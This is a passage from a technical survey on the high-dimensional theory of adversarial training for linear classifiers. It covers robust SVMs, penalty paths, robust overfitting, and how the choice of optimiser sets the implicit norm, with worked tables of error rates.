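So the learner chooses θ and α, gets the scores it would get on new data, and can then shift them by a total amount limited by α and the sampling ratio n/d. This shift is the part of the training performance that comes from fitting noise. A larger α allows a larger shift but worsens the alignment with μ. As n/d grows, the allowed shift shrinks and training scores become more like test scores.

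The earlier separability threshold also follows from this picture. The data are robustly separable when the budget is large enough to make every attacked score positive.

### The Moreau envelope and the fixed-point equations

How should the learner spend the budget? A multiplier 1/(2κ) on the squared shift turns the question into a separate small problem for each example. If X is the attacked score before the shift, the problem is to minimise ℓ(X + r) + r²/(2κ) over the shift r. Its optimal value is the Moreau envelope of the loss,

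M(X; κ) = min over t of  ℓ(t) + (X − t)²/(2κ),

and the t that attains it is the proximal point. The envelope is a smoothed version of ℓ that lies on or below it. For the hinge loss, the best shift is 1 − X when X lies between 1 − κ and 1. It is zero for larger scores and κ for smaller ones. The optimiser brings examples with small shortfalls exactly up to 1 and lifts the worst examples by a fixed amount.

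For ℓ2 attacks on the Gaussian mixture, the whole training problem has now become

min over θ and α, max over κ, of  E[M(X; κ)] − α²d/(2κn) + λL²,

with X = Vθ + Lg − εL, where g now stands for a single standard normal variable. Setting the three derivatives to zero and rearranging gives

- θ = V(n/d) E[r]
- α² = (n/d) E[r²]
- d/n = 2λκ + E[r(ε − g)]/L

where r is the best shift for the score X. These are equivalent to the equations that Taheri and colleagues derive for the same case. To solve them, start from a guess for θ, α and κ, compute the expectations numerically, update the three values, and repeat until they stop changing. The robust error is then Q(Vθ/L − ε).

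The first two equations also limit how good the classifier can be. Dividing one by the square root of the other gives

θ/α = V √(n/d) · E[r]/√(E[r²]) ≤ V √(n/d),

with equality only if every example receives the same shift. The classifier that reaches this limit simply averages the vectors yᵢxᵢ. No choice of convex loss, training radius or penalty λ does better on this data model under ℓ2 attacks.

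### Why the norm inside the loss causes trouble

α and θ determine the dual norm under an ℓ2 attack but not under an ℓ∞ attack, since two vectors with the same α and θ can have very different ℓ1 norms. The best direction for the perpendicular part of w is also no longer obvious under an ℓ∞ attack, because pointing it opposite to g gives the largest shifting budget but spreads weight over all d coordinates, which makes ‖w‖₁ large.

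With an ordinary ℓ1 penalty outside the loss, the optimisation would split into one small problem per example and one per coordinate. Adversarial training prevents this split by putting a sum over all coordinates inside the loss of every example. Taheri and colleagues restore it by introducing a scalar variable for the value of ε‖w‖∗ and a multiplier that ties the variable to the norm. The variable replaces the norm inside the loss, and the norm moves outside, where its multiplier acts like the weight of an ordinary penalty. Because the loss never decreases as the variable increases, it is enough to require the variable to be at least ε‖w‖∗, which keeps the problem convex.

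Each coordinate then has its own Moreau envelope, that of the absolute value function. The resulting weights have a simple form when the input coordinates are independent. Up to common constants, each entry of √d·w behaves like

soft( a√d·μⱼ + b·gⱼ ),

where gⱼ is standard normal noise and the function soft moves its argument towards zero by a fixed amount and returns zero for anything smaller than that amount. So training against ℓ∞ attacks acts on each weight as if it had observed the corresponding entry of μ with noise and then discarded small values.

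This requires a larger system, with eight unknown scalars in the ℓ∞ case and nine in the ℓ2 case with correlated input coordinates. The attack radius must also have the form ε₀/√d, as it did for the separability threshold.

### The error of the robust SVM

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi apply the CGMT to the robust SVM, working with its constraints rather than a loss. Their theorem covers the Gaussian mixture with n/d below the separability threshold, and assumes that the distribution of the entries of √d·μ converges, with finite moments. Under these conditions, the robust SVM's length, its component along μ and its dual norm all converge in probability. The three limits are part of the solution to a min-max problem in seven scalars, which determines them uniquely. Substituting them into the formula for Q gives the standard and robust errors.

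For ℓ2 attacks the theorem reduces to a search for the largest m such that some ρ satisfies

(n/d) E[(m − ρV + g)₊²] ≤ 1 − ρ²,

where ₊ replaces negative values by zero as before. This is the earlier separability condition for ℓ2 attacks, with m in place of the attack radius. The largest m is the limit of the margin γ, the ρ that attains it is the cosine between the SVM and μ, and the robust SVM has length 1/(γ − ε).

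The table gives the solutions for V = 2 and ε = 1. The last row lies above the separability threshold of about 2.1 examples per dimension, so its entries come from the three fixed-point equations for the hinge loss with λ tending to 0.

| n/d | Margin γ | Cosine ρ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.695 | 8.2% | 34.8% |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.739 | 7.0% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.771 | 6.2% | 29.4% |
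| 4 | 0.68 | 0.911 | 3.4% | 20.6% |

Quadrupling the data from 0.5 to 2 examples per dimension lowers the robust error by about 5 percentage points. Doubling the data from 2 to 4, which crosses the threshold, lowers the error by almost 9 points. A classifier built with the exact value of μ would have a robust error of Q(1), or 15.9%.

In the last row, adversarial training also helps on clean inputs. With n/d = 4 the clean data are still separable, since γ is positive, so clean training with a vanishing penalty would give the ordinary SVM. That classifier has a cosine of 0.794, a standard error of 5.6% and a robust error of 27.8%, all worse than the values in the table.

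### The error of penalised training

The theorem of Taheri and colleagues covers positive λ at any sampling ratio, whether or not the data are separable. It holds for any convex decreasing loss, for both the Gaussian mixture and generalised linear models, and for correlated inputs if the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix stay between two positive constants. The robust error converges to the formula's value at the unique solution of the scalar min-max problem. Under ℓ2 attacks, the result depends on the true vector only through its length and, for correlated inputs, its alignment with the covariance. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it also depends on how the entries are distributed, because soft-thresholding affects a few large entries differently from many small ones.

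To test the ℓ∞ formulas, they simulated a Gaussian mixture in d = 200 dimensions, with a mean of length 1 and normally distributed entries. They trained with the hinge loss and λ = 0.0001 by gradient descent, measured the error on 3,000 fresh examples, and averaged over 20 runs. The measured errors lie close to the predicted curves, although the formulas are for infinite d. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi found a similar match for unpenalised training in 400 dimensions, averaging over 100 trials.

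Both groups find that standard and robust errors fall steadily as n/d grows. Many other models show double descent, where the error rises as the number of examples approaches the point at which a perfect fit becomes impossible, and then falls again. Adversarial linear regression with squared loss behaves this way, but neither group sees double descent in these classification problems. Taheri and colleagues instead report a second sharp drop in error just past the separability threshold, like the one between the last two rows of the table.

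The effect of the training radius is less uniform. An ℓ2 training radius below the margin leaves standard accuracy unchanged. Above the margin, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that standard accuracy rises with the radius for every n/d they tried. The fixed-point equations explain the rise. A stronger attack puts more examples on the steep part of the loss, where the slope is about the same for all of them. These examples therefore receive about the same shift, and the classifier moves towards the simple average of the yᵢxᵢ. Just before the attack becomes strong enough to make w zero, w points in the direction of that average.

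Under ℓ2 attacks, the best training radius therefore does not depend on the test radius. The robust error Q(ρV − ε) falls as ρ rises at every test radius, so the best training radius is the one that gives the largest ρ. In the simulations of Taheri and colleagues on the Gaussian mixture, a larger ℓ2 training radius always lowered both errors.

ℓ∞ attacks behave differently. In Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's curves, the loss of standard accuracy on robustly separable data gives way to a rise once the radius exceeds the margin, and then to a second decline. The radius at which this second decline sets in shifts with n/d. Robust accuracy falls almost linearly in the separable range, but beyond it can rise for a while. They use the same radius for training and testing, so a rise means that better training has more than made up for a harder test.

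Taheri and colleagues vary the training and test radii separately. For test radii of 0.5/√d and 0.9/√d, the best training radius is typically larger than the test radius, and it grows as the data become scarcer. They see the same pattern on MNIST. When there are few examples per dimension, the training attack should therefore be stronger than the attack expected at test time, at least if the penalty is close to zero.

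Taheri and colleagues find that the training radius makes no difference to standard accuracy when data are very scarce, while Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that ℓ∞ training lowers it on separable data. Both can be right, because the attack's relative effect depends on n/d. The average of n noisy examples has entries of size about 1/√n, and the attack changes each coordinate by ε₀/√d, so the relative effect is about ε₀√(n/d). This vanishes as n/d goes to zero but is substantial when n/d = 1/2.

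The gains also depend on the data model. When the label is the sign of w⋆·x, Taheri and colleagues find that changing the training radius barely lowers the robust error at a fixed n/d, but adding data lowers it a good deal.

### Two orders of taking the limits

Taheri and colleagues say that their formulas for the logistic loss, evaluated with a vanishing penalty, recover the results of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi for the robust SVM. The theorem that the penalised solution tends to the robust SVM does not directly imply this, because it takes the limits in the opposite order.

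On a fixed dataset, λ first goes to zero, which leads to the robust SVM. Then n and d grow, and the error of the robust SVM converges to its predicted value. The formulas of Taheri and colleagues take these limits in the opposite order, with n and d growing at fixed λ before λ goes to zero. Changing the order of limits can change the result. For example, λn/(1 + λn) tends to 0 if λ vanishes first and to 1 if n grows first.

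The earlier proof does not rule out a difference here. For the logistic loss, it bounds the squared distance between the direction of w_λ and the robust SVM by roughly 4 log(n)/(M‖w_λ‖₂), where M is the largest robust margin. At a fixed λ, the length of w_λ is at most √(ℓ(0)/λ) for every n. The bound therefore grows with log(n) and eventually becomes too large to be informative.

For ℓ2 attacks on the Gaussian mixture, we can settle the question by letting λ go to zero in the three fixed-point equations. Take the hinge loss first, where r is the shortfall 1 − X, cut off at zero from below and at κ from above. Suppose that κ grows without bound as λ shrinks, so that the upper cut-off disappears. With m = ε + 1/L, the first two equations become

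ρ = V(n/d) E[(m − ρV + g)₊]  and  1 − ρ² = (n/d) E[(m − ρV + g)₊²].

These are exactly the conditions for the largest m in Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formula. So m equals γ, and L equals 1/(γ − ε), the length of the robust SVM. The third equation then simplifies to

2λκ = (γ − ε) E[(γ − ρV + g)₊].

The right side is positive if and only if ε < γ, so κ grows in proportion to 1/λ on robustly separable data and the assumption is consistent.

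With the logistic loss, the best shift raises all low attacked scores to about log κ and leaves the high ones almost unchanged. Dividing by L gives the same two equations to leading order, and the length grows like log(1/λ)/(γ − ε), as on a fixed dataset. The corrections shrink only logarithmically in 1/λ.

Both orders therefore give the same error in this case. The calculation is not a complete proof, because it assumes that the solution varies continuously as λ goes to zero. For ℓ∞ attacks, the same check would involve the full system of eight unknowns, and Taheri and colleagues state the result without proof.

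The calculation also indicates how small λ must be for the penalised classifier to match the robust SVM in practice. With V = 2, ε = 1 and n/d = 1, the hinge-loss cut-off κ is about 0.077/λ. At λ = 0.0001 the cut-off is about 770, while the shortfalls rarely exceed 10, so the cut-off has no practical effect and the penalised classifier is effectively the robust SVM. With the logistic loss, the classifier can still be far from the limit at the same λ, as it can on a fixed dataset.

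### Setting the penalty to exactly zero

Setting λ = 0 in the formulas is different from letting λ tend to zero. Taheri and colleagues conjecture that the λ = 0 equations have a solution exactly when the data are not robustly separable.

For the Gaussian mixture, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove that when n/d is above the separability threshold, the min-max problem for unpenalised training has a bounded solution, with unique values for the three numbers that determine the error. They also show that all minimisers of the training loss have the same standard and robust accuracy, even if the minimisers differ.

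The shifting budget makes the other half plausible for losses that never reach zero. Below the threshold, some choice of θ, α and shifts within the budget makes every attacked score positive. Scaling all three up together keeps the shifts within the budget, so there is no minimiser, for the same reason as on a fixed dataset.

The hinge loss is an exception, although Taheri and colleagues include it among the losses they cover. Below the threshold, this loss has many minimisers, so the conjecture should apply only to losses that stay positive.

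### Classes with different covariances

The standard CGMT requires all rows of the matrix to have the same distribution. If both classes share a covariance matrix Σ, we can meet this requirement by working with Σ^(1/2)w in place of w. But if the classes have different covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, no single change of variables works for both.

Akhtiamov and colleagues extend the theorem to this case. The primary problem now contains one term for each class, v₁·G₁Σ₁^(1/2)w + v₂·G₂Σ₂^(1/2)w, and the auxiliary problem replaces G₁ and G₂ each with its own pair of Gaussian vectors. With k groups of rows, the factor of 2 in the one-sided bound becomes 2ᵏ, which is harmless as long as k stays fixed. They apply the result to regression on data from several sources and to ordinary classification, but do not consider attacks. The attacked loss satisfies the convexity condition for the same reason as before,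 so the first step of the analysis should carry over. The reduction to scalars would need more unknowns, since the formulas would have to include a separate length of w for each covariance matrix.

### Data that are not Gaussian

Real inputs are not Gaussian, and the CGMT relies on a comparison of random processes that works only for Gaussian processes. The formulas may still apply more widely. Universality means that a limit depends on the data only through their means and covariances, as in the central limit theorem. Taheri and colleagues conjecture that the formulas are universal in this sense for sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

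Their evidence is a simulation in which every noise coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Under ℓ∞ attacks with training and test radii both 1/√d, the standard and robust errors match the Gaussian curves. They cite existing universality proofs for clean training and leave the adversarial case open.

The conjecture is reasonable when w spreads over many coordinates, because w·z is then a sum of many small independent terms and is close to normal. It would fail for a classifier that puts most of its weight on a few coordinates, since the distribution of the score would still depend on the shape of the noise in those coordinates. Strong ℓ∞ training favours weight vectors with many zeros, so a simulation is most needed in that case. Independent coin flips also differ less from Gaussian data than images do, because the pixels of an image depend on one another in complicated ways.

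### Following stochastic gradient descent step by step

All the formulas so far describe the end of training. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives equations for the whole course of stochastic gradient descent under ℓ2 attacks. The data come from a mixture of two Gaussian classes, whose covariance matrices may differ but must commute. The equations cover logistic regression, least squares and other losses that depend on the input through a single score.

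For an ℓ2 attack, the expected adversarial loss again depends on the weights w only through a few summary numbers, namely the length of w, its inner products with the class means, and a few quantities that involve the covariances and the true weight vector. Each training step changes these numbers by an amount of order 1/d, where d is the dimension, so the random fluctuations average out over a number of steps proportional to d. As d grows, the adversarial loss follows, with overwhelming probability, a deterministic curve given by a system of ordinary differential equations. The analysis has to start from non-zero weights because the Euclidean norm is not differentiable at w = 0.

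Sabelli uses the equations to study the learning rate in adversarial least squares with a single class. In ordinary least squares without label noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the minimiser. Under attack, no constant rate guarantees this. The dynamics resemble those of ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an ℓ2 penalty strength that both change during training. If they converge, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem with the limiting penalty strength.

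Sabelli also compares two idealised ways to set the learning rate. Exact line search picks the rate that lowers the adversarial loss most at the next step, while the Polyak step size picks the one that brings the weights closest to the minimiser. Exact line search does worse when the input directions have unequal variances and when the penalty implied by the current weights differs from the one at the minimiser.

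These equations assume that every step uses a fresh example, so the algorithm minimises the expected adversarial loss over the population and never revisits a fixed training set that it could fit perfectly. The equations therefore cannot describe the slow approach to the robust SVM, or a rise in robust error during repeated passes over the same data.

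## When removing the penalty raises the robust error

On robustly separable data, a vanishing penalty and unpenalised gradient descent both lead to the robust SVM, the classifier with the largest robust margin on the training set. On fresh inputs, however, its robust error can be many times that of a classifier trained with a positive penalty, even when every training label is correct.

### Robust overfitting in image networks

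The problem first drew attention in neural networks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained image classifiers adversarially and tracked their robust error on test images. The error was lowest soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then rose while the adversarial training loss kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives their results for ℓ∞ attacks.

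| Dataset | Attack radius | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (photos, 1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Early stopping was the best remedy. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and kept the network with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best network chosen using the test set. An ℓ2 penalty did not replace early stopping. Even with the best penalty weight they found, the robust test error fell as low as 46.4% during training but ended at 55.2%. Wider networks had lower robust errors, but they also overfitted if training continued.

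The effect persists six years later. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the best and last versions of ResNet-18 networks and finds many test images that the last version no longer classifies robustly but still classifies correctly without an attack. The problem can therefore occur without showing up in the standard error. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the effect is severe at large attack radii and mild at 2/255. One method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which gives the attacker and the learner different objectives, avoids the late rise but performs only about as well as older methods with early stopping. There is no single accepted explanation, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several, based on algorithmic stability, training dynamics and the complexity of the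 functions a network has to represent.

The cause is hard to identify in neural networks because the labels may contain errors and the training attack is only approximate. A linear classifier on synthetic data has neither problem.

### The same effect without any noise

Donhauser and colleagues draw d-dimensional inputs with independent standard normal coordinates and label them y = sign(x₁), so the true weight vector is (1, 0, …, 0). They train with the average logistic loss under an ℓ∞ attack.

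An ordinary ℓ∞ attack can push x₁ across zero, which changes the correct label. At radius 0.1 this is possible for about 8% of inputs, so the attack introduces some label noise. To exclude this noise, Donhauser and colleagues also train with consistent attacks, which leave x₁ unchanged. The dual norm in the loss then becomes ‖w⊥‖₁, where w⊥ is the part of w on the irrelevant coordinates. They test only with consistent attacks, so the true weights have a robust error of zero.

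In the paper's simulations with 1,000 examples and 8,000 dimensions, both the standard and the robust error rose as λ shrank, and they kept rising well after the classifier fitted every attacked training example. Ordinary and consistent training attacks gave similar results, so label noise from the attack cannot explain the rise.

Donhauser and colleagues also derive the limiting errors for an attack radius of ε₀/√d. The proof separates the first coordinate, which fixes the label, from the rest, which are independent of it, and applies the CGMT to the rest. This leaves an optimisation over six scalars for positive λ and seven for the robust SVM. Ordinary and consistent attacks have the same limit, because they differ only by the term ε₀|w₁|/√d, which vanishes. Donhauser and colleagues conclude that a positive λ is better from solving the theorem's error formulas numerically, and their simulations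 agree, but the theorem itself does not prove it.

The gain can be very large. One end of the penalty path is easy to calculate. When λ is very large, w is so short that the logistic loss is almost a straight line, and every example has the same influence. The solution then points along

soft(x̄, ε),

where x̄ is the average of the yᵢxᵢ, and soft is the same thresholding function as before, here applied with cut-off ε to the irrelevant coordinates only. For the robust SVM, the CGMT gives a small system of equations to solve. With n = 1,000, d = 8,000 and consistent attacks of radius 0.1, the approximate results are as follows, for weights of length 1.

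| | Very large λ | Robust SVM | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant weights that are not zero | 13 | 530 | 0 |
| Smallest attacked training score | below 0 | 0.26 | 0.001 |
| Average attacked training score | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Standard error | 1.7% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Robust error | 2.3% | 30% | 0% |

The heavily penalised classifier misclassifies about 16 of the 1,000 attacked training examples, while the robust SVM misclassifies none. However, the SVM's robust error on fresh inputs is 13 times that of the penalised classifier.

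### Why the robust SVM picks up irrelevant weights

Some training inputs have an x₁ very close to zero. The true weights barely classify them correctly, so the smallest training score under those weights is 0.001. To raise the score of such an example to 0.26, the robust SVM has to use coordinates that happen to agree with the example's label in this sample. In high dimensions the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so coordinates that help one example do little for the others, and the classifier ends up with many small weights, each of which an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit.

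Donhauser and colleagues give an explanation along these lines. A large λ favours a high average score, while a small λ favours a high minimum score. They conjecture that a large λ therefore leads to sparser weights, and support this with simulations.

The optimality conditions let us put a number on the difference. At the penalised solution, w is proportional to Σᵢ pᵢ(yᵢxᵢ − εg), where pᵢ is the negative slope of the loss at example i and g is a subgradient of the dual norm. An irrelevant weight is non-zero only if the noise in its coordinate, Σᵢ pᵢyᵢxᵢⱼ, exceeds ε Σᵢ pᵢ in size. If the pᵢ did not depend on that coordinate, the noise would have standard deviation √(Σᵢ pᵢ²). (They do depend on it slightly, which shrinks the surviving weights but does not change which ones survive.) The cut-off, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

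ε √n_eff, where n_eff = (Σᵢ pᵢ)² / Σᵢ pᵢ².

The effective number of examples, n_eff, equals n when all examples have equal weight and is smaller when a few dominate. At very large λ the cut-off is 0.1 × √1000 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations, and only about one irrelevant coordinate in 640 exceeds it. For the robust SVM, where the multipliers αᵢ replace the pᵢ, n_eff is only about 340, so the cut-off falls to 1.8 standard deviations and one irrelevant coordinate in 15 exceeds it.

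So a vanishing penalty acts rather like throwing away two thirds of the data. This can happen even when every label is correct, as long as some examples are harder to fit than others.

Early stopping works for a similar reason. While w is short, every pᵢ is close to 1/2, and gradient descent from zero moves roughly along soft(x̄, ε). The hard examples dominate the gradient only later, once the loss on the others is small. In the simulations of Donhauser and colleagues, gradient descent without a penalty had much lower standard and robust errors at its best point than after 500,000 steps. They have no proof for early stopping, however.

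They also avoided the robust SVM by flipping a moderate share of the training labels, which made the data no longer robustly separable. This lowered the robust error of unpenalised training, but they do not recommend it, and a well-chosen λ gave a lower robust error at every noise level.

The benefit of a penalty depends on the attack and the data. Donhauser and colleagues found almost no benefit under ℓ2 attacks on these data. With eight dimensions per example, the ordinary SVM and the plain average x̄ both have a cosine of about 0.27 with the true weights, so it hardly matters where on the path one stops. A penalty helps more under ℓ2 attacks in the Gaussian mixture with V = 2, ε = 1 and one example per dimension. There the robust SVM has a robust error of 31.6%, while a very large λ gives the direction of x̄ and a robust error of 21.5%. The two classes overlap in that model, so some of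 the examples that dominate the SVM lie on the wrong side of the true boundary.

### When clean training is more robust

Sometimes it is better not to train adversarially. In the data of Clarysse and colleagues, the first coordinate is yr/2 and the rest are standard normal noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate. The robust SVM for training radius ε_tr points along (r/2 − ε_tr, γ̃θ), where the unit vector θ separates the noise coordinates with the largest margin, γ̃.

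The robust error follows in one step. An attacker with test radius ε_te reduces the first coordinate of a fresh example to r/2 − ε_te, in the direction of its label. The noise coordinates contribute γ̃ times a standard normal variable. Hence

robust error = Q( (r/2 − ε_tr)(r/2 − ε_te) / γ̃ ).

This increases with ε_tr for every ε_te below r/2. The most robust choice is ε_tr = 0, which is clean training.

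Clarysse and colleagues prove this when there are fewer examples than noise coordinates, and extend it to small ℓ1 attacks. Their simulations use r = 12, d = 1,000, n = 50 and a test radius of 4, for which γ̃ is about 4.36. The formula gives the following errors.

| Training radius | Standard error | Robust error at radius 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 2 | below 0.01% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18% |
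| 5 | 8.4% | 32% |

Adversarial training at exactly the radius of the test attack gives a robust error 60 times that of clean training. It treats the one informative coordinate as unreliable and puts more of the weight on noise.

Clarysse and colleagues attribute the damage to a rise in standard error that outweighs a fall in susceptibility, the share of inputs on which an attack changes the prediction. Their explanation holds for weaker signals. With r = 6 and a test radius of 2.5, raising the training radius from 0 to 2 lowers susceptibility from about 36% to 35% and raises the standard error from 2% to 25%. But in the table above, the standard error is only 0.3% at a training radius of 4, and nearly all of the damage comes from higher susceptibility.

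A penalty does not help here, because the problem comes from the training radius and tuning λ cannot fix it. At very large λ, the noise part of w is the average of 50 noise vectors, and its length is about 4.47 instead of γ̃. The robust error at training radius 4 is then 18.5%, slightly higher than the robust SVM's.

Experiments on images support the same conclusion. Clarysse and colleagues trained networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images and let the attacker black out a 2 × 2 square. They tuned the learning rate and the weight penalty separately for each method, using held-out robust error.

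| Network | Robust error, clean training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 55% | 63% |
| VGG16 | 60% | 65% |
| ResNet34 | 64% | 66% |
| ResNet50 | 62% | 68% |

For VGG11, adversarial training lowered susceptibility from 43% to 34% but raised the standard error from 40% to 48%. With more training images, adversarial training became the better method.

On a bird-recognition task with 20 training images, where the attacker could brighten or darken the bird, early stopping narrowed the gap between the two methods but did not close it. The robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after clean training. Adversarial training began to help at around 200 images. These attacks all remove part of what identifies the object, so the results are weak evidence about the small ℓ∞ changes that most work on images considers.

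### When a perfect fit does no harm

Benign overfitting means that a classifier fits noisy training data perfectly and still does well on fresh data. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2023) prove that this can happen in adversarial training. Their data follow a mixture x = yμ + ξ with a small share η of the labels wrong, where ξ has independent sub-Gaussian coordinates. They run gradient descent on the exponential loss without a penalty, so the classifier tends to the robust SVM and fits the wrong labels too. Its robust error is still close to η, about the best possible when the same share of test labels is wrong.

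Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem requires

- a dimension d of at least n² and at least n‖μ‖₂²
- a small η, below some fixed constant
- an attack radius ε below the margin γ and below ‖μ‖₂²/‖μ‖∗, where ‖μ‖∗ is the dual norm of μ.

For the robust error to approach η with n fixed and d growing, ‖μ‖₂ must also grow faster than d^(1/4) but no faster than √d. A bounded attack radius ε is then small enough for ℓp attacks with p at most 2. For larger p, Chen and colleagues require ε to be of order ‖μ‖₂/d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The theorem covers every finite p but not ℓ∞.

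With so many dimensions, the training examples are almost orthogonal and have nearly the same length, so fitting one hardly affects the others. Chen and colleagues show that the largest and smallest losses on individual examples stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training. No small group of hard examples dominates the training, and n_eff remains a fixed fraction of n. Examples with wrong labels have only a small share of the total weight, so the correctly labelled ones have more influence on the classifier.

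Averaging the examples shows where d^(1/4) comes from. The average is (1 − 2η)μ plus noise of length about √(d/n). On a fresh example, μ contributes about ‖μ‖₂² to the score, while the noise contributes a random amount of size √(d/n). The contribution from μ is therefore the larger one if ‖μ‖₂ is well above (d/n)^(1/4). An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the average, a reduction of about εd/√n when noise dominates the norm. The attack is harmless if ε is well below ‖μ‖₂²√n/d.

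In simulations with 50 examples, 10% wrong labels and dimension d up to 2,500, the robust error fell steadily to 10% as d grew when ‖μ‖₂ was d^0.3 or d^0.4. When ‖μ‖₂ was d^0.2, the error fell at first and then rose. ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.01 gave the same pattern, although the theorem does not cover them.

Chen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on only those CIFAR-10 images that fit a Gaussian mixture well. Robust overfitting became much milder, and with two classes it almost disappeared. This evidence is weaker because the filter may also have removed the hardest images. However, Donhauser and colleagues removed hard images from MNIST and still saw robust overfitting in small networks, so removing hard images does not always prevent it.

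The three linear results differ in their assumptions and also in what they compare.

| | Donhauser and colleagues | Clarysse and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | none | none | a small share |
| Length of the class mean | 0.8 | 6 | grows faster than d^(1/4) |
| Dimension | 8n | 20n | at least of order n² |
| Attack | ℓ∞, costs the robust SVM half its average score | removes two thirds of the signal | small relative to the signal |
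| Comparison | robust SVM with positive λ | adversarial with clean training | robust error with the share of wrong labels |

With 1,000 examples, the theorem of Chen and colleagues would need at least a million dimensions and, at that dimension, a class mean well above 32 in length. Donhauser and colleagues use 8,000 dimensions and a class mean of length 0.8. The attack is too strong on the data of Clarysse and colleagues, because the bound is useful only if 4ε is less than the length of the class mean. This limits ε to 1.5, while the attack has radius 4. Chen and colleagues warn that results for d of order n² are not directly comparable with those for a fixed ratio n/d.

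Their theorem also does not show whether a positive λ, or clean training, would have done even better. The bound on the robust error gets worse as the training radius grows.

### Tracing the error along the path

The training loss cannot show which case applies, so λ or the stopping time has to be chosen using held-out data. For a linear classifier this takes little computation, because the robust validation error is the share of held-out examples with y(w·x) ≤ ε‖w‖∗, where ε is the radius expected at test time.

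1. **Compute both ends of the penalty path.** If ε is below γ, solve for the robust SVM. For the other end, take the average x̄ of the training yᵢxᵢ and subtract the nearest point to it with attack norm at most ε. Under an ℓ∞ attack this is soft(x̄, ε), now applied to every coordinate, and under an ℓ2 attack it points along x̄. If the second classifier has the lower validation error, the limit λ → 0 is already ruled out.

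2. **Fill in the path.** Fit the classifier for values of λ spaced by factors of about 3, starting from the large end, and plot the robust validation error against log λ. With early stopping, plot it against the logarithm of the number of steps. For networks, the results of Rice and colleagues favour tracking training time even when there is also a penalty.

3. **Check that a rise is real.** With 1,000 validation examples and a robust error of 30%, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.4 percentage points. Comparing two classifiers on the same examples is more precise. If b examples are robustly correct only under the first and c only under the second, the difference in error rates is (b − c)/1000, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/1000.

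4. **Repeat with smaller training radii, including zero.** Keep the validation radius fixed. If clean training has the lowest robust error, the data resemble those of Clarysse and colleagues, and more examples or a smaller training radius will help more than a different λ.

5. **Look at n_eff.** The training weights pᵢ give it at no extra cost. If it falls well below n as λ shrinks, while the validation error rises, a few hard examples are determining the classifier, and training should stop at the λ with the lowest validation error. If n_eff stays close to n, the robust SVM is probably close to the classifier at the large-λ end, and the choice of λ matters little.

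The validation error of the chosen λ slightly underestimates its error on new data, because the same examples were used to choose it. A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate.

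## Matching the penalty and the optimiser to the attack

The robust SVM is the shortest w that gives every attacked training example a score of at least 1. So far "shortest" has mostly meant shortest in Euclidean length, but every norm defines a robust SVM of its own:

minimise ‖w‖ᵣ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖∗ ≥ 1 for every i,

where ‖w‖ᵣ is the ℓr norm for some r ≥ 1. The attack fixes the dual norm in the constraint. The norm in the objective is a choice, which people often make without noticing when they pick an optimiser. Under ℓ∞ attacks it can change the robust error by more than 20 percentage points.

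### Three ways to set the norm

The most direct way to match training to the attack is to add an explicit penalty. As λ goes to zero, the penalty λ‖w‖ᵣʳ leads to the robust SVM for the ℓᵣ norm, by the theorem of Rosset and colleagues and its extension to attacked data.

Without a penalty, the choice of optimiser determines which norm is implicitly regularised. Gradient descent belongs to a family called steepest descent, in which each step is the vector of a given ℓr length that lowers the loss fastest. For r = 2, this is an ordinary gradient step. For r = 1, it is coordinate descent, which changes only the weight whose derivative is largest in absolute value. For r = ∞, it is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

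Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, prove that steepest descent in the ℓr norm, with the exponential loss and infinitely small steps, reaches the largest robust margin relative to that norm from any starting point. The proof follows the earlier argument for gradient descent, with ‖w‖ᵣ in place of the Euclidean length. The theorem as stated includes ε = γ, but the proof relies on the training loss tending to zero, which requires ε < γ. For r = 2, Feng and Paudice also cover finite steps.

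For the earlier training points (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), the three norms give the following directions under an ℓ∞ attack, expressed as angles from the first axis.

| Norm of w | Optimiser | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | coordinate descent | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| ℓ2 | gradient descent | 26.6° | 20.6° | 0° |
| ℓ∞ | sign descent | 45° | 45° | 0° |

The ordinary and robust SVMs have the same direction when the penalty is the dual norm of the attack. Since ℓ1 is the dual of ℓ∞, the ℓ1 direction does not change with ε under ℓ∞ attacks. Coordinate descent therefore has the same limit with or without adversarial examples, as long as that limit is unique.

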